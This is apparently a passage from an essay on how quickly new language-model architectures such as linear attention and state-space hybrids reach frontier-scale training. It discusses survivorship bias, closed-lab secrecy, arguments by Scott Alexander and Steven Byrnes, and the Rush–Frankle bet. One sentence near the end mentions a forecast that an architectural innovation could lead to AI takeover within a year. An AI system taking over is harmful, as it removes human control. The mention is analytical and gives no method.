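A better sample starts from designs that someone listed before their fate was known, and then follows all of them. The 2021 study by Narang and colleagues provides one, because they set out every modification they would consider and reported on the failures too. Under the heading "Architectures" they list eight kinds of change:

- transparent attention, which lets the decoder draw on every encoder layer
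- the Evolved Transformer
- the Synthesizer, which produces attention weights without comparing tokens
- the Funnel Transformer
- lightweight and dynamic convolutions
- mixtures of experts
- product key memory, a large table from which the network reads a few entries per token
- the Universal Transformer

Of these eight, only mixtures of experts have become common in very large models, as far as public documents show, compared with all eight of the architecture changes in Barnett's list.

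The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Narang and colleagues listed smaller changes under other headings, and two of those, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, are also on Barnett's list. They also tested only published ideas, so their sample leaves out failures that were never published. The sample suits a forecast about published designs with good reported results, but it would overstate the prospects of an idea a researcher had just thought of.

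*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) collected innovations from a survey of large language models and checked whether each of the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted them by June 2023. This method partly avoids survivorship bias because it can include innovations that none of those models adopted. But a survey of large language models is likely to favour methods that large models already use, so many failures never enter the sample.

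Revising a list of architectures can also bias it. Tay and colleagues published their survey of efficient attention in September 2020, when few of its designs had been tried at scale. When they revised it, they added mixtures of experts because these had shown "recent signs of promise". That was sensible for a survey, but it would bias a follow-up study because the designs were added based on how well they were doing.

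### Following the 2020 survey to December 2026

The following count therefore covers 13 designs from 2019 and 2020 and leaves out the later additions. It also omits the Set Transformer, which was built for unordered sets, and the Axial Transformer, which was built for images and video. An exact rule counts a design only if a model uses it as published, while a family rule also counts it if a model uses the same general idea.

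| Designs | General idea | Exact design in a frontier run | Family in a frontier run | Family in a run above 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | Fixed pattern of comparisons | Arguable (GPT-3) | Yes (GPT-3) | Yes |
| Longformer, ETC, BigBird | Fixed pattern plus global tokens | No | Yes (GPT-3) | Yes |
| Reformer, Routing Transformer, Sinkhorn Transformer | Choosing comparisons by content | No | No confirmed case | Yes (MiniMax-M3) |
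| Linear transformer, Performer | Memory of fixed size | No | Only if K3 or a similar model qualifies | Yes (MiniMax-01) |
| Linformer | Compressing the keys and values of the whole text into a short list | No | No | No |
| Synthesizer | Attention weights without comparing tokens | No | No | No |
| Transformer-XL, Compressive Transformer | Passing saved vectors from one segment of text to the next | No | No | No |
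| Total of 13 | | 0 or 1 | 4, or 6 with K3 | 9 |

The success rate is between 0 and 8 percent under the exact rule and 31 percent under the family rule. It rises to 46 percent if K3 crossed the frontier threshold, and to 69 percent with the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. All these figures use the same designs and closing date, so the choice of rule affects the estimate far more than the correction for censoring did in the invented sample.

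Both rules fail in some cases. Even the transformer would not pass the exact rule. The 2017 version rescaled vectors after each attention and feed-forward step, and Narang and colleagues write that all transformer implementations had since moved the rescaling to before the step. If a design fails whenever someone improves it, almost nothing will count as having reached scale.

The family rule counts too many successes. It credits BigBird with a success in GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, two months before the BigBird paper, so BigBird would have a negative lag. The rule also counts GPT-3's local attention as four successes. The total also depends on how broadly a family is defined. Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values separately, whereas Linformer mixes tokens from the whole text, but both use low-rank compression. Grouping them together would add Linformer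 to the successes and bring the total to 10 of 13.

Grouping the designs into families avoids counting one event several times. The 13 designs belong to six families, one of which contains the Sparse Transformer, Longformer, ETC and BigBird. Only one family is known to have been in a frontier run, and three of the six have been in a run above 10²³ FLOP. Fixed patterns took about 13 months to reach that lower threshold, and linear attention took about four and a half years. Content-based selection took between five and a half and six and a half years, depending on whether DeepSeek-V3.2, a converted full-attention model, counts. The median lag for these three families is four and a half years, but when all six are included, it took about six years for half of them to reach the threshold.

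A stricter but workable rule would count an architecture as a success only if a model keeps the step that the original paper presented as its contribution. The linear transformer passes at the lower threshold, because MiniMax-01 keeps the running sums that replaced the table of scores. No large language model is known to use Reformer's random hashing, BigBird's random links or Performer's random projection. The Sparse Transformer is a borderline case, since GPT-3 used only its local pattern. This rule gives one or two successes out of 13.

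Estimates also depend on when the follow-up ends. Tan and colleagues' inventory of model releases has no hybrids among its six records from 2022 and 2023, 9 among 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from the first nine months of 2026. A follow-up that stopped in 2023 would have missed the return of linear attention. The inventory is a curated selection, so these shares are only a rough guide to how common hybrids are.

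### When did linear attention begin?

Linear attention has several possible starting dates. The table shows the time from each to the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, on the provisional assumption that K3 was a frontier run.

| Starting point | Date | Time to K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer (Katharopoulos and colleagues) | June 2020 | 6 years 1 month |
| Delta rule for linear attention (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber) | February 2021 | 5 years 5 months |
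| Gated DeltaNet (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh) | December 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | October 2025 | 9 months |

Both the longest and the shortest lag are defensible. K3's memory still works by the running updates from 2020, which supports a lag of six years. The shortest lag is defensible because the 2020 version predicted text much worse than full attention, and K3 took both its memory rule and, as Raschka points out, its lack of position embeddings from Kimi Linear.

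The six-year figure includes the time researchers spent repairing the idea, waiting for longer contexts and writing fast code, whereas the nine-month figure covers only the time one company took to enlarge a design it had developed and tested itself. A forecaster estimating how soon a newly published idea will matter should therefore use the first kind of figure, and the second kind is for someone who already has a version that works in a 48-billion-parameter model.

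The nine-month estimate is also more exposed to survivorship bias, because Kimi Linear stands out as a starting point only because K3 came after it. Researchers published many other versions of linear attention between 2020 and 2025. An estimate that starts from a late version should also count the time from each of those, and most of them have not yet reached frontier scale. MiniMax's version would need separate treatment, since the company adopted it and then dropped it.

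K3 was probably below the compute threshold, so it may not count as a success. A definition based on performance might include it, since the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts it close behind the leading closed models on many benchmarks. Tan and colleagues list a second candidate from August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention. With 95 billion active parameters, it would need about 88 trillion tokens of pretraining to cross the threshold. If neither model qualifies, linear attention's lag can't be measured yet, though six and a half years have passed since the 2020 paper and 14 months since Kimi Linear.

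### What closed laboratories do not publish

The companies with the largest training runs publish the least about them. xAI, for example, has not described the architecture of Grok 4. The inventory by Tan and colleagues covers only publicly documented models and has no entries for GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Barnett acknowledges that by relying on open models he misses innovations at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scales.

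Undisclosed architectures make the follow-up period shorter than it looks. The last frontier model whose architecture OpenAI described in detail was GPT-3, in May 2020, a month before the linear transformer paper. OpenAI's published descriptions of its frontier models therefore contain no evidence for or against the use of linear attention. The phrase "unused for six and a half years" describes the open models, most of which fall below the frontier threshold. Jeff Dean's remark that Gemini 3 is still a transformer doesn't help much, since a transformer can have many sparse layers.

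A few hidden adoptions could change an estimate considerably. Suppose that in the invented sample, a closed laboratory had secretly used both designs with eight years of observation, each after four years. The Kaplan–Meier steps become:

| Year | Designs still waiting and observed | Reached scale | Chance of still waiting | Chance of having reached scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
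| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |

The chance of reaching frontier training by year 6 rises from 33 to 55 percent, and the sample now has a median lag of 6 years. Secrecy therefore makes the estimated chance too low, and it makes the estimated lag too long when a design reaches an open model years after a closed one.

A cautious analyst could treat each company's record as unobserved after it stopped publishing. That is more honest than recording a failure, but a Kaplan–Meier estimate is then reliable only if secret runs resemble public ones. They may not, since a company has more reason to hide a design that gives it an advantage.

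Secrecy can also push the estimates the other way. Leaving out failures that companies never publish makes the success rate of all ideas look higher than it is, though it doesn't affect the success rate of published designs. A company may also invent a design, use it in a frontier run and never describe it, which would be a fast success that nobody outside the company can count.

### When "good" means "it scaled"

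It is partly fair to object that most of the failures on these lists were never good architectures, and so have no bearing on how quickly good ones reach scale. BigBird, for example, cannot generate text token by token, so its absence from language models is not evidence about the speed of adoption.

Excluding unscaled designs on the grounds that they were bad is circular if the only evidence against them is that nobody scaled them. Every good design then reaches scale by definition. This also makes the estimated time to scale too short if people dismiss designs as bad when they take a long time. A forecaster in 2022 who called linear attention bad because nobody used it would have excluded one of the slowest cases.

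Avoiding this bias requires judging architectures using only evidence from before the outcome. For example, Narang and colleagues tested eight kinds of architecture in 2021, and three improved on the baseline: mixtures of experts, product key memory and some versions of the Synthesizer. All three used more parameters than the baseline, but their selection did not depend on later adoption. Of the three, mixtures of experts became common in very large models, a success rate of one in three, whereas counting only the architectures that were later adopted would have given a rate of one in one.

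Three cases are far too few for an estimate. A stricter standard would require an advantage at several model sizes, against a well-tuned baseline, in a study by people who did not invent the design. The newer modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested would be a suitable set to track. Anyone could follow them from May 2026 onward, if they set the criteria for success now.

The label must also apply to one version of a design at one date. Linear attention would have failed such a test in 2020, but the version in Kimi Linear would probably have passed in 2025. The nine-month lag therefore describes a good architecture better than the six-year lag does, but a forecaster who uses it must also find every other version that would have passed, including those that no company has scaled.

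## Would a good new architecture reach scale quickly?

Linear attention came close to frontier training about six years after its first paper. Some writers expect the next good design to get there much faster. Their argument has three premises:

1. The transformer took about five years to go from a research paper to a commercially successful product.
2. Most of those years went into building large computers and software, which now exist.
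3. Companies would soon recognise a better design and pay to train it.

If all three are true, the next success should take well under five years.

Scott Alexander makes this case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is answering people who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. They conclude that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. A paradigm is broader than an architecture, and his examples include the first neural networks, modern deep learning and the transformer.

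Alexander estimates the wait for the next paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something T years old will probably last about another T years. In its usual form, the chance that nothing has replaced it after t more years is T/(T + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of no equally important successor by 2029 is 9/12, or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of one. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance of a successor reaches 25 percent after about five years. These estimates don't include the lag between invention and large-scale use, which he expects to be short because "we've already scaled up".

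Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to work more like the brain, made a similar argument in 2025. He imagines telling someone in 2018 that a paradigm consisting of a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of papers, and produce models that pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad problems. The listener would have thought this extremely unlikely, yet language models did it. Byrnes concludes that a new paradigm has roughly even odds of going from obscurity to AGI within seven years, and that seven years is probably an overestimate because researchers now have far more compute and better software.

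He also makes a much stronger claim, that the right paradigm would need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022 and could perhaps be trained on a single gaming GPU. In that case it would not need a frontier training run, and the lag would hardly matter. He bases this claim on his estimates of what the brain computes. The architectures covered here offer no precedent for it, since even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels is estimated at a factor of about 77.

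### When the clock starts and stops

Alexander counts five years from the transformer paper in June 2017 to ChatGPT in late 2022. GPT-3, the first known frontier run in this history, appeared in May 2020, less than three years after the paper. But attention had already improved machine translation about three years before the transformer paper, and counting from then to GPT-3 makes the lag about six years.

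The transformer is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded. One critic of Byrnes pointed to backpropagation, the method for computing a network's gradients, which he dated to 1970, about four decades before the image network AlexNet showed how well it worked at scale. He also cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought in 2024 that his own 2022 research plan would need at least another decade to produce human-level AI.

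Byrnes accepts that a research programme usually takes much longer than seven years from its first obscure paper, but he counts from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. The starting point matters in the same way for linear attention, where the count is six years from 2020 but nine months from Kimi Linear. Byrnes's choice makes the lag short almost by definition, because it leaves out the years when hardly anyone was interested. His measure may suit someone who has just seen an impressive result, but it does not help anyone judge a paper published today, because nobody knows how many more obscure papers will follow it.

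### Computers and tools that already exist

The strongest part of the argument is that a new design could use clusters that are already running. GPT-3 used about 13,000 times as much compute as the larger transformer of 2017, and companies had to assemble the machines along the way. Moonshot needed only nine months to scale its linear attention from a 48-billion-parameter model to one with 2.8 trillion.

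Software has improved too. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, wrote a widely read guide to the transformer's code. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush recalled that the original code was closely tied to Google's infrastructure and hard for outsiders to read. PyTorch, now a standard tool for building neural networks, had only just become popular. Byrnes adds that open-source software for every part of large training runs, from splitting the work between machines to saving progress, is far more developed than in 2018.

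However, a new architecture still needs someone to provide the computers for a large training run. Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs. At the same speed, a run at the frontier threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year on those GPUs, or four weeks on about 93,000 GPUs. Few companies own that many, and those that do are using them for models they expect to work. Alexander's promise of quick access applies only to "any frontier lab willing to bet on it".

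Existing tools also favour existing designs. General cluster-management software would help almost any new design, but fast matrix-multiplication kernels would not help one that needs other operations, as Barham and Isard found with capsules. Rush described a loop in which chipmakers build the transformer into hardware, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. He thought this might be the fastest way to larger models in the short term but harmful in the long term.

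A new kind of model may also need data that nobody has collected. World models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, are one example. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, the head of one start-up calls current general-purpose versions "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they would need vastly more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Text for language models was already on the internet in 2017, whereas start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

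### Recognising a good design

Companies recognised the transformer quickly. Rush was working on translation software when the paper came out, and he says the architecture was useful right away because it improved the best translation results by a sizable amount. But he could not have foreseen how important it would become elsewhere.

The value of most designs is not that obvious at first. One Astral Codex Ten reader, replying to Alexander, said he had left a doctoral programme in AI in 2016, four years after AlexNet, because he thought deep learning was a fad.

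Recognizing a good design takes time even when everybody reads the evidence correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of new designs would work at scale, and that a test at moderate size passes 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a design is good by 80/20, or 4.

| Independent tests passed | Odds that the design is good | Chance |
|---|---|---|
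| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 to 49 | 8% |
| 2 | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| 3 | 64 to 49 | 57% |
| 4 | 256 to 49 | 84% |

In the earlier example, a company that would learn of a failed run only at the end needed a 50 percent chance of success to try a design that halves compute, and an 82 percent chance for one that saves 18 percent. Reaching those chances here takes three or four passed tests in a row. If each test takes half a year to design, run and publish, one and a half to two years would pass before trying a good design made sense. The wait could be longer, because repeated tests at the same size tend to miss the same problems.

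A spectacular result speeds up recognition. If only 2 percent of bad designs could produce it, one such result would raise the chance that a design is good from 2 to 45 percent. Quick recognition is therefore plausible for a design with an enormous advantage on a task people already care about. It is much less plausible for one like linear attention, which started out worse than its competitor and improved over several years.

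Byrnes concedes part of this. He expects a new paradigm to struggle to attract attention and money until it does something that language models cannot, and language models can already do a lot. Alexander goes further and says companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling the old one still works. In that case, a good design might go unused for years. Alexander claims that if scaling stalls, companies will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress will resume with whichever one works.

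A good new architecture could reach scale quickly, at least in terms of compute. The most thorough small-scale comparison that Wang and colleagues describe takes about 10²² FLOP per design, so comparing 30 designs would take 3 × 10²³, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. But the search can only find designs that are ready to scale. A company that searched in 2022 would have tested linear attention without most of its later fixes and rejected it, probably correctly. Alexander's scenario is also little help in estimating the lag from publication, since the design that rescues progress may have been published a decade earlier.

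### Where the money went in 2026

Investors are funding alternatives without waiting for scaling to stall. Transformer reports that three start-ups each raised about a billion dollars or more in 2026:

- AMI Labs, which LeCun started to build world models
- World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li
- Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to train AI without imitating human data

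OpenAI also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures.

These deals are good evidence that companies can raise money before they have a product. Ineffable has none, and AMI Labs had no plans to generate revenue when it raised its money. But the founders were already famous, so the deals are weak evidence that an unknown researcher with a better design could raise similar amounts. Unreasonable Labs, a less prominent company that combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million. In addition, most of the money is for new kinds of training and data, and some of the resulting systems may well use transformers.

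### Early versions may blend in

Several researchers who replied to Byrnes expect a new paradigm to arrive gradually. Go programs, for instance, took years to pass through the range of human ability. The researchers argue that somebody will have a weaker version of the paradigm before anyone has the full one. Companies will combine that version with language models, so its early benefits will look like a continuation of existing trends. They also argue that the paradigm will probably need huge amounts of compute when it first becomes useful, and will run on modest hardware only later.

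Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the brain's learning algorithm has a fairly simple core. In his view, a system without the core would do nothing that language models can't, and a system with it would need little further work. He doubts that the other parts of a brain-like system would help a language model much, since researchers already know about them and use them where they help. One participant offered an analogy that supports him. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that each worked, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

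The architectures in the preceding sections mostly blended gradually with existing ones. Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation networks. Hyena became more useful once Together AI mixed it with full attention, and K3 still has 24 layers of full attention among its linear ones. Capsule researchers also borrowed from attention. These cases make gradual blending the better default assumption for a new architecture, but they don't refute Byrnes, who expects a break because the next paradigm would differ from all of them.

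Blending shortens the time to first use, since a company can put a new kind of layer into part of a network and keep the rest, but it also makes the first use less dramatic. A separate online discussion considered a forecast that a single architectural innovation in the 2030s would lead to an AI takeover within a year. One participant thought that if a big innovation did come, a milder path was more likely. A new design would appear in 2027, overtake the transformer in 2029, and then make AI improve perhaps one and a half to two times as fast as before. In that scenario, the lag would be short but there would be no sudden jump in progress.

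Another participant in that discussion pointed out that performance can improve smoothly even when the underlying design changes completely, because people start using a new technology when it becomes slightly better than the old one. Cars did not develop from horses, but early cars were only a little better than horses.

### Do failures slow down a real success?

A defender of the short lag can answer the survivorship objection by arguing that the question is how fast a design would reach scale *if it works*. More failed designs in 2017, for example, would not have delayed the transformer. Failed designs lower the chance that any particular design works, but they aren't evidence of how quickly a working one would reach scale.

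This reply is right that the chance of reaching scale is different from the lag before reaching it, so architectures that never reached scale, such as capsule networks, should not be averaged in as infinite lags. But two problems remain.

The list of successes is incomplete because it leaves out designs that will succeed later. In the Kaplan–Meier example, the median lag among successes would double once two waiting designs reached scale. Limiting the question to designs that work does not remove this bias toward short lags, because those two designs also work.

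Designs that fail can also directly delay one that works, by using up tests. Suppose companies can afford three large tests a year and choose them at random from a pool of promising designs, one of which is good.

| Designs in the pool | Chance that the good one gets a test in a given year | Year by which it has probably had a test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1st |
| 10 | 30% | 2nd |
| 30 | 10% | 7th |

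The good design is equally good in every row, and the wait is longer in the last row only because 29 bad designs look just like it. Seven years is too pessimistic for a design like the transformer, because real companies choose better than at random and the transformer stood out enough to be tried ahead of other designs. When a design's advantage is modest or appears only at scale, part of the delay comes from the number of failures that look similar.

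The reply is therefore strongest for the final stage, once a company has a version that does well in a model of moderate size. Earlier failures hardly matter by then, and nine months is a reasonable guess for how long that stage takes, based on one case. The reply is no reason to prefer five years over ten as an estimate of the whole time from first publication.

### Thirty candidates a year

Successful architectures can be frequent even if each design has a very low chance of success. Suppose researchers publish 30 serious candidates a year and each has a 2 percent chance of eventually reaching scale. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of a year's designs succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 percent. Over three years of designs, the chance rises to 84 percent.

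It can be true both that almost no new architectures reach scale and that another one will soon. This is possible even with a long lag. If every success took six years, the successful designs published six years ago would be reaching scale this year.

But candidates are not independent. Many are variants of one idea, such as the dozens of versions of linear attention. They depend on the same chips and on demand for the same things, such as long contexts. They also compete for the same few large clusters, and a company that adopts one design for long texts has less reason to adopt another.

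Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that conditions suit new designs. If they do, each candidate has an 8 percent chance of success, and otherwise it has none. The average chance is still 2 percent.

| Assumption | At least one success from one year's designs | From three years' designs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent candidates | 45% | 84% |
| Shared conditions that change at random every year | 23% | 54% |
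| Shared conditions that stay the same for all three years | 23% | 25% |

All three rows have the same expected number of successes, 0.6 per year, but shared conditions make successes cluster, with long gaps between clusters. In the last row, two more years of trying add almost nothing, because publishing more designs does not end a bad period.

Hybrid models seem to have been adopted in a cluster. Mamba and StripedHyena drew wide attention in December 2023, and about two years later several developers had hybrids. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4, and describes the trend as "getting adopted everywhere at once". Counting these as four independent successes would overstate how easily new architectures spread. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a quiet stretch, such as 2020 to 2023, that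 nothing will ever replace full attention.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

Rush has a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, who was a professor at Harvard when Potts interviewed Rush in October 2022. Frankle bet that a transformer-like model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it.

Rush took his side partly because of S4, a state-space model that had done well on long inputs. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. He wanted to believe that someone in a laboratory with a small budget could still invent something radically new.

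But he already expected to lose. Training a very large model requires collecting compute and building systems years ahead, so he thought companies would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He called it a bet about "the sociology of science" as much as about language processing. If he was right, existing clusters don't remove the delay that Alexander thinks is over, because it comes partly from companies' caution about such expensive projects.

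Two forecasting sites have run questions on the bet. Manifold has a play-money market, *Is attention all you need?*. Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading, has *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), written by will_aldred and elifland.

| Site | Date | Chance that a transformer-like model still leads | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
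| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | – |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | – |

The forecasts on both sites moved towards Frankle but still differed widely. Neither crowd is large, and a play-money price can stay wrong for a long time because traders earn little by correcting it. One Manifold trader gave up a bet on Rush after deciding that researchers would mostly stop searching for architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Uncertainty about the rules may also have kept the Manifold price low.

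The main gap in the rules is hybrids. A Manifold user who asked Rush reported that he counts a mixture of experts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another user asked about Jamba, a model that mixes attention with Mamba layers, and got no clear ruling. K3 is also hard to classify because its full-attention layers make it transformer-like, but its other layers work as recurrences, which is closer to what Rush was betting on.

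Other questions avoid the problem by defining in advance what counts as a transformer. Manifold has a market on whether transformers will lose their dominance, and under its rules a hybrid with transformer components does not count as a loss. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts a model must have, including self-attention, and which changes to them are allowed. That market stood at 63 percent in October 2025.

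K3 is unlikely to decide the wager because it trails the leading closed models. If one of those models used mostly linear attention, Rush would have a case, but nobody outside the company that built it would know.

Even a clear win for Frankle would not prove that new architectures spread slowly. The bet depends on which architecture leads most benchmarks, and leading them is much harder than being used in one frontier run. A state-space hybrid could have reached scale in 2026 and still lost to a transformer on most benchmarks.
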